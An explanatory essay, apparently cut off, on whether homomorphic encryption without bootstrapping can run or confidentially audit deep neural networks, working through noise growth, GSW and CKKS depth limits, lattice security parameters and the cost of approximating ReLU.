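# Can homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping run or audit deep neural networks in secret?

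## Encrypted computation and the two uses at stake

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data. A client encrypts its input and sends the resulting ciphertext to a server. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts without the key, learns nothing about the unencrypted values (the plaintexts), and sends back another ciphertext. The client decrypts it to get the result of the same calculation on the plaintexts.

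Henzinger (2024), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption (part I)*, her notes for an MIT course, traces the idea to 1978, when Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested it. Craig Gentry, then a doctoral student at Stanford, proposed the first secure scheme for arbitrary calculations in 2009. Cryptographers also require that the returned ciphertext stay short however long the calculation was, a property that Halevi (2017) defines as compactness in the tutorial *Homomorphic Encryption*. Without this requirement, a server could attach its program to the ciphertext and leave the client to decrypt the input and run the program.

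### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme simple enough to work by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit b (a 0 or a 1), the client picks a random whole number q and a small random whole number r, and computes c = pq + 2r + b. The ciphertext c lies close to a multiple of p, and the gap 2r + b is odd when b is 1 and even when b is 0. To decrypt, the client measures the gap between c and the nearest multiple of p and checks whether it is odd. Someone without p cannot measure this gap because they do not know where the multiples are.

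Take p = 1001. Let A = 1001 × 20 + 6 + 1 = 20,027, which hides a 1 with a gap of 7, and let B = 1001 × 35 + 10 + 0 = 35,045, which hides a 0 with a gap of 10. The server knows A and B but not p.

| Server computes | Gap to a multiple of 1001 | Decrypts to | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| A × B | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| A × A × B | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| A × A × A × B | 3,430, which the client reads as 427 | 1 | 0 |

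Adding ciphertexts adds their gaps, and multiplying ciphertexts multiplies their gaps. Decryption is correct as long as the gap stays below half of p (here 500.5). In the last row the gap has grown to 3,430, so the ciphertext is now closer to a different multiple of 1001. The client measures a gap of 427 instead of 3,430, and decryption gives a wrong bit with no sign of an error.

This gap is the ciphertext's noise. Addition increases it slowly. The server could add A to B seventy times before decryption failed, but decryption fails after only three multiplications by A. In general, van Dijk and colleagues observe, adding k numbers increases the noise by at most a factor of k, while multiplying two can double its number of digits.

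### Why the noise has to be there

It would be convenient to leave r out. But then every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone holding a few of them could recover p, or something close to it, by computing their greatest common divisor, which is easy even for enormous numbers. Some of the systems that Rivest and his co-authors proposed in 1978 had just this weakness. In Gentry (2022), *Homomorphic encryption*, a survey for mathematicians, noise is the ingredient that "hardens" a simple but insecure scheme, and the price is that a scheme which allowed unlimited operations now allows only a limited number. (With p = 1001 a laptop could try every key, of course. Real keys are far larger.)

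The schemes that people use for neural networks get their security from a related problem called learning with errors, or from a variant of it with more algebraic structure. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, illustrates it with a puzzle in which four secret whole numbers satisfy a list of equations such as

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17)

where "mod 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, and each right-hand side may be off by one. The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). Putting it into the equation gives 262, which leaves a remainder of 7, so this particular equation is off by one.

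If the equations were exact, four would normally be enough to find the secret by the schoolbook method of combining equations to cancel unknowns. With errors this method fails, because combining equations also combines their errors, and by the time one unknown remains, the accumulated error hides its value. Regev gives two main reasons to think the problem is hard when there are many unknowns. The best algorithms he could cite take time exponential in the number of unknowns, and an efficient solution would also solve long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

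Encryption adds the message to the right-hand sides of such equations. The key holder uses the secret to subtract the part that depends on it, leaving the message plus a small error, which rounding removes. Every operation by the server makes the error larger. According to Henzinger, once the error passes a threshold, the ciphertext is garbled and not even the key holder can decrypt it correctly.

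### Depth, and three kinds of scheme

The amount of noise that builds up depends more on how many multiplications happen in sequence than on how many there are in total. Multiplicative depth is the largest number of multiplications on any path through a computation. Suppose the server has to multiply eight encrypted numbers. It can multiply them in pairs to get four products, multiply those in pairs to get two, and then multiply the last two together, for a depth of 3. Or it can start with the first number and multiply by the others one at a time, for a depth of 7. Both methods take seven multiplications and give the same answer.

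The order of the multiplications makes no difference in the toy scheme, since the server ends up with the same integer either way. It matters in the schemes that came after 2011, which greatly slow the growth of the noise by trimming it as the calculation proceeds, but the trimming uses up a budget. In CKKS, the scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that dominates encrypted machine learning, each ciphertext has a level, the number of multiplications in sequence it can still undergo. Every multiplication lowers the level by one, as Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) explain in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*. Multiplying the eight numbers as a tree uses three levels, and multiplying them as a chain uses seven.

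Cryptographers sort schemes by how far they can go:

- A somewhat homomorphic scheme handles a restricted class of calculations. The term is informal. The toy scheme belongs here, since it copes only with polynomials of low degree.
- A leveled scheme handles every calculation up to a depth that the client names when it generates the keys. Any depth is possible in principle, but a larger one demands larger numbers throughout and therefore slower arithmetic.
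- A fully homomorphic scheme handles calculations of any depth with one set of keys.

All known fully homomorphic schemes reach unlimited depth through bootstrapping, which Gentry introduced in 2009. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption and obtains a new, low-noise ciphertext of the same value. A strictly leveled scheme never bootstraps, so the calculation must stop when its levels run out.

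CKKS can run with or without bootstrapping, and a paper with "fully homomorphic" in its title may describe a calculation that never bootstraps. Leveled encryption has no fixed maximum number of layers, because the client can always set it up in advance to support more depth. Much of the dispute is about the resources this takes. The depth limit is easiest to see in the 2013 scheme of Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, known as GSW, because its ciphertexts are matrices and the server multiplies messages by multiplying those matrices.

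### What a neural network requires

The neural networks considered here are stacks of linear layers with non-linear functions between them. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using weights that the developer set in training. A common non-linear function, ReLU, then keeps the positive sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. The non-linear functions can't be dropped, because without them any number of linear layers would be equivalent to a single one.

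Homomorphic encryption handles weighted sums well. They need only additions and one round of multiplications, so a linear layer uses about one level. Non-linear functions are harder because the server can only add and multiply, and no finite combination of these operations equals ReLU, which involves a comparison. The usual solution is a polynomial activation, which stays close to the original function over the range of values the network is likely to produce. A closer fit over a wider range generally requires a higher degree, and a higher degree requires more depth. A polynomial of degree 8 needs at least three multiplications in sequence (x², x⁴, x⁸), so a network of ten linear layers, each followed by such a polynomial, uses about forty levels, thirty of them for the polynomials.

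Language models add softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions using exponentials and a division. Lim and colleagues say that approximating these operations uses a lot of multiplicative depth, and that the bootstrapping this triggers is often the main bottleneck. In 2026 they judged that existing systems for encrypted language models "remain far from practical deployment".

### Private deployment

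In the more familiar use, somebody wants a model's answer without showing the operator the question. Lim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants a language model to summarise a patient's history. The user could instead run the model on their own device, but Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, points out that many devices are too weak for this and that shipping a proprietary model to them risks leaking it. With homomorphic encryption, the model stays with its operator, who knows the weights but sees only ciphertexts of the input and output.

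Small networks already run this way. In a companion article, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) reports timings for networks that his team at Google automatically converted to work on encrypted inputs. A credit-card fraud detector with three linear layers and two rounds of non-linear functions took about 2 seconds on a single processor thread, roughly 4,000 times as long as the half millisecond it took unencrypted. The network was shallow enough to need no bootstrapping, and encryption reduced its precision by about two bits. Larger examples took from 30 seconds, for a network-intrusion detector, to 20 minutes, for a ten-layer network that detects a spoken keyword, and needed 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory.

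So leveled encryption can certainly run some neural networks in secret. But a three-layer fraud detector is far simpler than the models most people now mean by AI, and the dispute is about the networks in between.

### Confidential audit

In the other use, an outside party wants to test a model that its owner will not hand over. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, according to an estimate cited in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), and a thief could misuse them. The evaluator has secrets too. A developer that sees the test questions can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then means little. The evaluator may also want to hide its methods, and the paper gives the example of Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently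 outside it. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret.

Evaluators now mostly send their questions through the model owner's interface and trust the owner not to keep them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, did not trust this arrangement with their fully hidden questions, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set.

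Several authors have proposed homomorphic encryption as a solution. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists it among the tools for remote testing, on the grounds that an evaluator could run checks on a model's parameters without seeing them unencrypted. In *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), yp-edu, a blogger who calls himself a beginner in the field, sketched a more detailed plan. The evaluator publishes an encrypted test set, the model runs on it, a further encrypted calculation computes the accuracy, and the two parties, each holding part of the key, jointly decrypt only the score. He conceded that this was impractical as described because it would need a new key for every model and a new accuracy calculation for every data set.

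Some proposals do much less computation under encryption. In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026), the server computes only the scores of a safety check under encryption, rather than running a model. It can do this, for instance, by multiplying two encrypted lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The key holder then decrypts the scores and compares them with a threshold. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so the depth limit hardly matters.

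An auditor could also use a trusted execution environment instead of homomorphic encryption. This is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents and can prove which program it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions inside one. Homomorphic encryption by itself offers no such proof. Halevi notes that the client typically cannot tell whether a ciphertext came from the agreed calculation, which is a problem for an auditor who has to know which model produced the answers.

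### The question in dispute

Opinion divides three ways on whether homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping can handle inference, the running of a trained model, for deep networks. Some hold that fixing the multiplicative depth in advance rules deep networks out, because every layer adds sequential multiplications and raising the limit soon requires too much computation. Others reply that designers can fit networks within the limit by using fewer layers and simpler polynomials. A third group regards the limit as real but avoidable, and would accept the extra computation of bootstrapping whenever a network reaches it.

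A separate question for audits is whether encrypted computation of any depth gives the evaluator and the owner the assurances they need, or whether secure hardware, mathematical proofs and joint computation between the parties do so better.

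## How GSW-style encryption limits sequential multiplications

Before 2013, ciphertexts in schemes built on learning with errors were lists of numbers, and multiplying two of them produced a much longer list. The server had to compress the product with key material that the client published beforehand, one large matrix for every level of depth. Gentry, Sahai and Waters (2013), in *Homomorphic Encryption from Learning with Errors*, removed the need for this key material by making the ciphertexts square matrices, whose product is no larger than its factors. Their scheme, GSW, is slower than the schemes used for neural networks, but its noise is easy to track from one multiplication to the next, so a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the depth limit.

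### The secret key as an approximate eigenvector

A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix C if multiplying v by C only stretches it, so that Cv = μv for some number μ, the eigenvalue. In GSW the ciphertext is C, the secret key is v and the message is μ. If the equation held exactly, the scheme would be worthless, since anyone can compute the eigenvectors of a matrix by standard methods. GSW therefore adds a small error vector e, which is the noise:

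Cv = μv + e

Now take two ciphertexts, with C₁v = μ₁v + e₁ and C₂v = μ₂v + e₂. Adding them gives (C₁ + C₂)v = (μ₁ + μ₂)v + (e₁ + e₂), so the messages add and the errors add. For the product,

C₁C₂v = C₁(μ₂v + e₂)

= μ₂C₁v + C₁e₂

= μ₂(μ₁v + e₁) + C₁e₂

= μ₁μ₂v + μ₂e₁ + C₁e₂

The product matrix therefore encrypts μ₁μ₂, with a new error of μ₂e₁ + C₁e₂. For example, suppose the key is v = (100, 101). To decrypt, the client multiplies the matrix by v, divides the first entry of the result by 100 and rounds.

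| Ciphertext | Rows of the matrix | Matrix times v | True message | Error | Client reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | (2, 1), (1, 2) | (301, 302) | 3 | (1, −1) | 3.01, so 3 |
| C₂ | (4, 1), (2, 3) | (501, 503) | 5 | (1, −2) | 5.01, so 5 |
| P = C₁C₂ | (10, 5), (8, 7) | (1505, 1507) | 15 | (5, −8) | 15.05, so 15 |
| P × P | (140, 85), (136, 89) | (22585, 22589) | 225 | (85, −136) | 225.85, so 226 |

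The formula gives the third error as 5 × (1, −1) + C₁ × (1, −2) = (5, −5) + (0, −3) = (5, −8). In the last row, μ₂e₁ multiplies the error e₁ by the message 15, and C₁e₂ multiplies the error e₂ by a matrix whose entries have grown to 10. Growth in either the message or the matrix entries would soon ruin decryption, so the scheme has to suppress both.

### Keeping messages and matrix entries small

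To keep the messages small, the client encrypts only bits, and the server calculates with NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. NAND gates alone can perform any calculation on bits. The NAND of two bits is 1 − μ₁μ₂, so the server computes it under encryption as I − C₁C₂, where I is the identity matrix. The output is also a bit, so μ₂ never exceeds 1 and the term μ₂e₁ is never larger than e₁.

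The server keeps matrix entries small with a technique that Gentry and his co-authors call flattening, which requires a key with a special form. The client starts from a shorter secret list s and builds the key v by multiplying each number in s by 1, 2, 4 and so on, using every power of two below the modulus q. All arithmetic wraps around at q. The server can then replace a large matrix entry with its binary digits. For example, if q is 16, an entry of 13 that multiplies a secret number s₁ becomes the four entries 1, 0, 1, 1, which multiply s₁, 2s₁, 4s₁ and 8s₁. Both versions contribute 13s₁.

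After a multiplication, the entries are no longer all 0 or 1, so the server flattens them again. Suppose four consecutive entries in a row have become (1, 2, 1, 1). Multiplied by s₁, 2s₁, 4s₁ and 8s₁, they contribute 1 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 17 times s₁, which equals s₁ modulo 16. The server therefore replaces them with (1, 0, 0, 0), which it can do without knowing s₁. The row's product with v stays the same, so flattening adds no error.

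Flattening requires a larger ciphertext matrix. If the underlying learning-with-errors problem has n unknowns and q has ℓ binary digits, the matrix has N = (n + 1) × ℓ rows and N columns.

The client publishes a long list of noisy equations involving its secret, like those in Regev's puzzle. To encrypt a bit μ, the sender fills each row of a matrix with the sum of a random selection of these equations, then adds μ times the identity matrix and flattens the result. The sums look random, so they hide μ. Multiplying the flattened matrix by v leaves only μv plus the sum of the selected errors for each row.

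### The noise after L levels

Suppose two ciphertexts each have an error of at most E in every entry, and the server runs them through a NAND gate. The term μ₂e₁ contributes at most E, since μ₂ is 0 or 1. The entries of C₁ are also 0 or 1, so each entry of C₁e₂ is a sum of at most N errors and contributes at most NE. The new error is therefore at most (N + 1)E.

Each gate in sequence multiplies the bound by N + 1. If a fresh ciphertext has an error of at most B, the error after a circuit of depth L is at most

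(N + 1)^L × B

To decrypt, the client picks an entry of v that lies between q/4 and q/2, which always exists because v contains the powers of two. It multiplies the matching row of the matrix by v, divides by that entry and rounds. The answer is right as long as the error is at most q/8, because dividing q/8 by something larger than q/4 gives less than one half. Decryption is certain to be correct if

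q > 8 × B × (N + 1)^L

or, counting in bits,

log₂ q > L × log₂(N + 1) + log₂ B + 3

The number of bits in the modulus thus grows in proportion to the depth, at a rate of log₂(N + 1) bits per level.

Flattening greatly reduces the size of the modulus needed. Gentry and colleagues show that without it, if the matrix entries are bounded only by B, like the errors, one multiplication turns a bound of B into (N + 1)B². The number of bits in the error bound therefore more than doubles at every level. With N around 434,000 and a starting bound of 20, ten levels would need a modulus of roughly 23,600 bits without flattening and about 195 bits with it.

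### How large the modulus may be

Security limits how large a modulus the client can choose. The errors in the published equations have a fixed, small size, so they shrink in proportion to the modulus as it grows. When they become too small relative to the modulus, known algorithms for finding short vectors in lattices recover the secret. The client can compensate by raising the dimension n, which is the number of unknowns.

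Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues (2024, *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*) calculated the largest modulus that gives 128-bit security, the usual standard, at each dimension. This means that every attack they tried would take more than 2¹²⁸ operations, as estimated by an open-source program called the Lattice Estimator. The table gives their limits for secret keys made of −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3.19. The last column gives the limits from the older *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018), which many software libraries still use.

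| Dimension n | Largest modulus, 2024 guidelines | Largest modulus, 2018 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (2¹²) | 106 bits | 109 bits |
| 8,192 (2¹³) | 214 bits | 218 bits |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 430 bits | 438 bits |
| 32,768 (2¹⁵) | 868 bits | 881 bits |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 1,747 bits | none given |
| 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 3,523 bits | none given |

Bossuat and colleagues call the older parameters "somewhat outdated" because attacks have improved since. On its *Security Guidelines* page, HomomorphicEncryption.org, the community that adopted the 2018 standard, also describes the newer tables as more up to date. The two versions differ by only one to three per cent of the modulus. In both, the dimension grows almost linearly with the bit length of the modulus, at about 38 unknowns per bit.

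Each additional level adds log₂(N + 1) bits to the modulus, and each additional bit requires about 38 more unknowns. N is the product of the number of bits and the number of unknowns, so it grows too, which slightly increases the bits needed for every level. The parameters still converge because the bits per level depend only on the logarithm of N. Between the first and last rows of the table, N grows about a thousandfold, while the bits per level rise only from 19 to 29.

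The client fixes GSW's depth limit in advance by picking a dimension whose modulus is large enough. Adding one more level later requires generating larger keys and encrypting all the data again. Gentry and colleagues expected bootstrapping to become attractive beyond some depth, despite the heavy computation it requires.

### What five levels cost

At dimension 4,096, the 2018 standard allows a modulus of at most 109 bits. The matrix then has N = 4,097 × 109 = 446,573 rows, so each level uses log₂(446,574) ≈ 18.8 bits. If the holder of the secret key encrypts the data, with one error of at most 20 in each row (about six standard deviations), B uses 4.3 bits and the decryption margin uses 3. The remaining 101.7 bits are enough for 5.4 levels, so the depth is 5.

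A flattened ciphertext has N² entries of one bit each. That is 2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 25 gigabytes, to encrypt a single bit.

With the current limit of 106 bits, N falls to 434,282 and the ciphertext to 23.6 gigabytes, but the depth is still 5. If the sender encrypts with the public key instead of the secret key, each row accumulates the errors of several hundred thousand published equations. The fresh error may then reach about 12,600 rather than 20, and the depth drops to 4.

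At dimension 32,768, the old limit of 881 bits gives 35 levels. The new limit of 868 bits gives 34 levels, and one encrypted bit then takes up 101 terabytes.

The computation is also slow. Even when the server stores one of the two matrices compactly, as ordinary numbers instead of binary digits, a single NAND gate at dimension 4,096 takes N² × (n + 1), or nearly 8 × 10¹⁴, additions of 106-bit numbers. At ten billion additions a second, the gate would take 21 hours.

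These depths assume the worst case, in which every error has its maximum size and the same sign. In practice errors partly cancel. If they behaved like independent random numbers, the growth per level would fall to roughly the square root of N, and the same modulus would support about twice the depth. Designers who accept a tiny chance of wrong decryption can use some of this extra depth, but the modulus still limits the number of sequential multiplications.

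### The ring version

Practical versions of GSW avoid matrices of this size by replacing the numbers in the equations with polynomials of n coefficients, multiplied under the rule that xⁿ = −1. Multiplying by such a polynomial is equivalent to multiplying by an n × n matrix whose rows are shifted copies of the first, with some signs reversed, so the server stores only the first row. This variant of the problem is called ring learning with errors, and n is now the ring degree.

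A ring ciphertext is a matrix of polynomials with 2ℓ rows and 2 columns. It takes up 4nℓ² bits, while the non-ring version takes up about n²ℓ². The ring version is therefore about n/4 times smaller, or about 1,000 times at dimension 4,096 and 8,000 times at dimension 32,768. The table applies the noise bound to the current limits, with fresh errors of at most 20.

| Dimension n | Depth, plain GSW | One encrypted bit, plain GSW | One ciphertext, ring GSW |
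|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5 | 24 GB | 23 MB |
| 8,192 | 9 | 384 GB | 188 MB |
| 16,384 | 18 | 6.2 TB | 1.5 GB |
| 32,768 | 34 | 101 TB | 12 GB |
| 65,536 | 64 | 1,640 TB | 100 GB |
| 131,072 | 122 | 26,700 TB | 813 GB |

The ring version reaches nearly the same depth. In the worst case, a polynomial multiplication can enlarge the error about twice as much, which adds one more bit of error per level and reduces the depth from 34 levels to 33 at dimension 32,768. The ring version's gates also need far less computation. With fast polynomial multiplication, a gate at dimension 4,096 takes one to two billion multiplications, which run in seconds.

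But ring ciphertexts still grow with depth. Each doubling of the depth makes them about eight times as large, because their size is proportional to nℓ² and both n and ℓ double. Gentry and colleagues noted that a ring version would be straightforward to build but somewhat slower than the best ring schemes of the time.

Ciphertexts shrink further if the server uses larger digits. With digits from 0 to 255 instead of 0 and 1, a ring ciphertext at dimension 4,096 takes 3 megabytes instead of 23. But each digit can then multiply an error by up to 255, so each level uses 25 bits instead of 20, and the depth drops from 5 to 3.

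The limits for the ring version also rest on an assumption that the plain version does not need. Bossuat and colleagues ignored the special structure of ring problems because nobody knew how to exploit it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the algorithm's advantage grows with the ring degree, and it takes time n^O(log n), far less than exponential in n. The American encryption standards keep the ring degree at 256 and reach higher security in another way, but homomorphic encryption raises the ring degree to gain depth, which increases the attack's advantage.

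No one can run the attack. CIRG estimated that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest standardised parameters, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that it helps only at extremely large degrees. ChatGPT, prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derived a classical attack on some ring variants that is also impractical. It is slightly faster than exponential, but Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, gives no size at which it would overtake the usual attacks, because the numbers are astronomical. The table of limits therefore stands for now. Anyone who wants to avoid the ring assumption could return to plain GSW, on which Anthropic found no better attack, and accept the factor of n/4.

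### Long chains of fresh bits

The two inputs of a multiplication contribute differently to the new error, μ₂e₁ + C₁e₂, but the bound (N + 1)^L does not reflect this. The first ciphertext's error is multiplied only by the message μ₂, which is 0 or 1, while the second's is multiplied by the whole matrix C₁, which can increase it by a factor of up to N. Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan used this asymmetry in 2014.

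Suppose that the server keeps a running product and multiplies it, time after time, by a newly encrypted bit. It always puts the running product first and the fresh ciphertext second. If the running product has an error of at most E and the fresh ciphertext an error of at most B, the new error is at most

E + NB

Each step adds at most NB to the old error, which keeps its size if the new bit is 1 and disappears if it is 0. After T steps the total error is at most (TN + 1)B, so the noise grows by addition, whereas a tree of gates multiplies it. If the two ciphertexts were swapped, every step would multiply the accumulated error by N.

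Multiplying about a million encrypted bits (2²⁰) tells the client whether all of them are 1. In a tree, this takes 20 levels, which the table above shows is too many for dimension 16,384, so the client needs 32,768. In a chain, with GSW and fresh bits, it needs a modulus of only about 44 bits. That fits at dimension 2,048, where Bossuat and colleagues allow 53 bits. The chain therefore needs smaller parameters than the tree, the reverse of the introduction's example with eight numbers. The chain is slower, though, because its million multiplications have to run one after another, whereas a server with enough processors could finish the tree in 20 rounds.

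A chain that only multiplies bits is not very useful by itself, but branching programs make it useful. A branching program is a calculation that reads one input bit at a time. At each step it is in one of a few states, and that bit determines the next state. For example, a program can check whether a list contains an odd number of 1s using two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switching between them whenever it reads a 1.

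The server stores the current state as a short list of encrypted bits, with a 1 in that state's position. Each step multiplies this list by a small table determined by an encrypted input bit. In the programs used here, each column of the table contains a single 1, so each new entry carries over noise from only one old entry, plus a fixed amount from the fresh table. The noise therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

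A theorem of David Barrington connects this with depth. Any circuit of depth d, made of gates with two inputs, can be turned into a branching program with only five states and at most 4^d steps. Each extra level of depth can therefore quadruple the number of steps, and with it the noise and the running time. Four times the noise takes only 2 more bits of modulus, instead of 19 or more. But a circuit of depth 10 needs up to a million steps, a circuit of depth 20 up to a trillion, and a circuit of depth 34 up to 3 × 10²⁰. The asymmetry trades a longer running time for a smaller modulus, which is worthwhile when the circuit is shallow. Decryption is shallow in this sense, which is why GSW chains later became the core of fast bootstrapping.

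### Why chains do not solve the problem for neural networks

GSW-style encryption needs a fresh ciphertext at every multiplication to keep noise growth slow, but in a neural network only the input is fresh. After the first layer, every value is computed from earlier results and carries their noise. When the server squares such a value, as it must in a polynomial activation, both factors have an error E, and the second factor's error is multiplied by up to N. The same happens when a language model's attention layers multiply two lists of computed values.

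Ordering the factors well helps a little. To compute a power such as x⁸, the server can put the running product first and the layer's output x second in each multiplication, so that x takes the place of the fresh ciphertext. If the messages were bits, computing the whole power would then multiply the error by one factor of N instead of three. But the next layer multiplies this enlarged error by N again, so the error still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

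Linear layers are less of a problem if the server knows the weights. It can multiply a ciphertext by any known number while increasing the error by at most a factor of N. For small weights, repeated addition is better, because the error grows only by a factor of the weight's size.

Message size is the other obstacle. The error grows slowly along a chain only because μ₂ is 0 or 1 in the term μ₂e₁. A network calculates with real numbers, which the server would have to represent as whole numbers of, say, eight bits. Each step in a chain could then multiply the old error by 255, using up eight bits of modulus, and the error would again grow exponentially.

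Worse, the messages outgrow the modulus. Squaring an eight-bit number repeatedly gives 16, 32, 64 and then 128 bits, so after four squarings the result no longer fits into the 106 bits available at dimension 4,096, even without noise. An ordinary program would round after each step and drop the low digits, but plain GSW has no efficient way to do this. For a polynomial of degree d, Gentry and colleagues limit the inputs to roughly the d-th root of the modulus q. At degree 16 with a 106-bit modulus, the inputs must therefore be shorter than seven bits.

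The server could encrypt each bit of every number separately and compute only with NAND gates. This would keep messages small, but multiplying two eight-bit numbers would take many gates in sequence, each using a full level. Some designers have still built networks around GSW chains by reorganising the calculation so that fresh encrypted bits enter it often enough.

### How BGV and CKKS spend the modulus

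Most work on encrypted networks uses schemes that limit the growth of errors and messages by giving up part of the modulus after each level of multiplication. Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan's scheme BGV, for exact arithmetic on whole numbers, does this to control the error. In Gao and Yates's *Leveled Homomorphic Encryption Schemes for Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, multiplying two BGV ciphertexts with errors of at most E gives an error of about 2ntE², where n is the ring degree and t limits the size of the messages. Without correction, the error's number of digits would double at every level, as in GSW without flattening. The server therefore uses modulus switching, which scales the whole ciphertext down from a modulus Q to a smaller modulus q, shrinking the error in the same proportion and leaving the message unchanged. Gao and Yates choose the moduli so that the error always falls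 back below n, and by their worst-case formulas this takes about 46 bits of the modulus per level at ring degree 16,384 with 16-bit messages. CKKS uses nearly the same operation, called rescaling, to control the size of the encoded message. It stores a real number multiplied by a large scaling factor, so a product carries the factor twice. Dividing by the factor once restores the scale and drops the lowest digits, a rounding step that GSW lacks.

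A sample CKKS setting from Bossuat and colleagues uses 427 of the 430 bits allowed at ring degree 16,384. Of these, 120 bits go to an auxiliary modulus that the server needs to compress products. The remaining 307 consist of a 40-bit base, which must remain at the end so that the client can decrypt, and seven slices of 38 bits. The depth is therefore 7, and the results are accurate to about 22 binary digits.

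Ring GSW reaches 17 levels at the same ring degree, but these are levels of NAND gates, and one ciphertext takes 1.5 gigabytes. A CKKS ciphertext at that degree takes about 1.3 megabytes and holds 8,192 real numbers, which the server multiplies in one operation. For a network with thousands of values in each layer, seven CKKS levels are far more useful than 17 levels of gates, even though each CKKS level uses more of the modulus.

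## The case that the depth limit rules out deep networks

At ring degree 16,384, secure CKKS parameters provide seven levels, but the introduction's ten-layer network, with a polynomial of degree 8 after every layer, needs about forty. Critics of homomorphic encryption without bootstrapping cite gaps like this one to argue that the depth limit rules out deep networks. A fair test of their argument has to use the largest parameters in the security tables and networks designed to use fewer levels.

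### Levels available

The security limits apply to the total modulus, but CKKS cannot use all of it for levels. After the server multiplies two ciphertexts, or rotates one to move its numbers to other positions, the client's key no longer decrypts the result directly. The server converts the result back with an evaluation key from the client. This conversion, called key switching, requires the auxiliary modulus that took up 120 of the 427 bits in the sample setting at degree 16,384.

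The server cuts the ciphertext into pieces for the conversion, and the auxiliary modulus must be at least as large as one piece. With three pieces, the auxiliary modulus takes up about a quarter of the total bits. Using more pieces makes it smaller and frees bits for levels, but Bossuat and colleagues note that the evaluation key contains one ciphertext per piece and that key switching time grows in proportion to the number of pieces. The table uses their limits, with the 40-bit base and 38-bit slices from their sample setting.

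| Ring degree | Largest total modulus | Levels with three pieces | Levels with a 60-bit auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 868 bits | 15 | 20 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 bits | 32 | 43 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 bits | 68 | 90 |

The last column is close to the maximum. At ring degree 65,536, reaching it means cutting the ciphertext into 44 pieces, which increases the size of one evaluation key from 82 MB to about 1.25 GB. A network needs dozens of these keys for its different rotations.

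A single component of a network can use up such a budget. *FESC* (2026) describes encrypted inference for state-space models, which read a long text by updating a running state. The updating step, or scan, runs without bootstrapping and uses 17 levels for 128 positions, 19 for 256 and 23 for 1,024. With 40-bit slices, the 19 levels take 880 bits, which is one bit under the 2018 standard's limit of 881 but over the current limit of 868.

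### What one ReLU costs

A server that can only add and multiply produces, after k multiplications in sequence, a polynomial of degree at most 2^k. An accurate ReLU therefore needs a minimum depth, because a polynomial's degree limits how closely it can approximate ReLU. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, and Sergei Bernstein studied the best polynomial approximations of |x| in 1914. Between −1 and 1, the best polynomial of degree n differs from |x| by about 0.28/n at worst, so the error for ReLU is about 0.14/n. Each extra level of multiplication can double the degree, so it at best halves the error.

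| Levels | Highest possible degree | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0044 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.00055 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.00007 |

The sharp corner of ReLU at zero causes this slow progress. Smooth functions need far fewer levels. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) approximates GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many language models use, with a polynomial of degree 47, which needs only six levels.

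Encrypted image classifiers often aim for a ReLU error of about 2⁻¹³, or 0.00012, which takes at least 11 levels by Bernstein's result. The usual method takes a few more. It first approximates the sign of x by applying three polynomials in turn, each of which moves positive numbers closer to 1 and negative ones closer to −1. Polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27, for example, use 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 levels. The server then computes x × (1 + sign)/2, which brings the total to 14. A single polynomial of degree about 1,150 would use three fewer levels but need many more multiplications in total.

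These errors are for inputs between −1 and 1. If the values in a layer run from −40 to 40, the server has to scale them down first, and the error in the original units is 40 times as large. Designers can't assume a narrow range, because a polynomial quickly grows to huge values outside the interval it was fitted to, and one such value can corrupt the whole output.

In *RBOOT*, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also treat high-degree polynomials as the standard but inefficient way to compute ReLU. They save depth by merging ReLU into a step of bootstrapping, which doesn't help a scheme that never bootstraps.

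### Counting a whole ResNet-20

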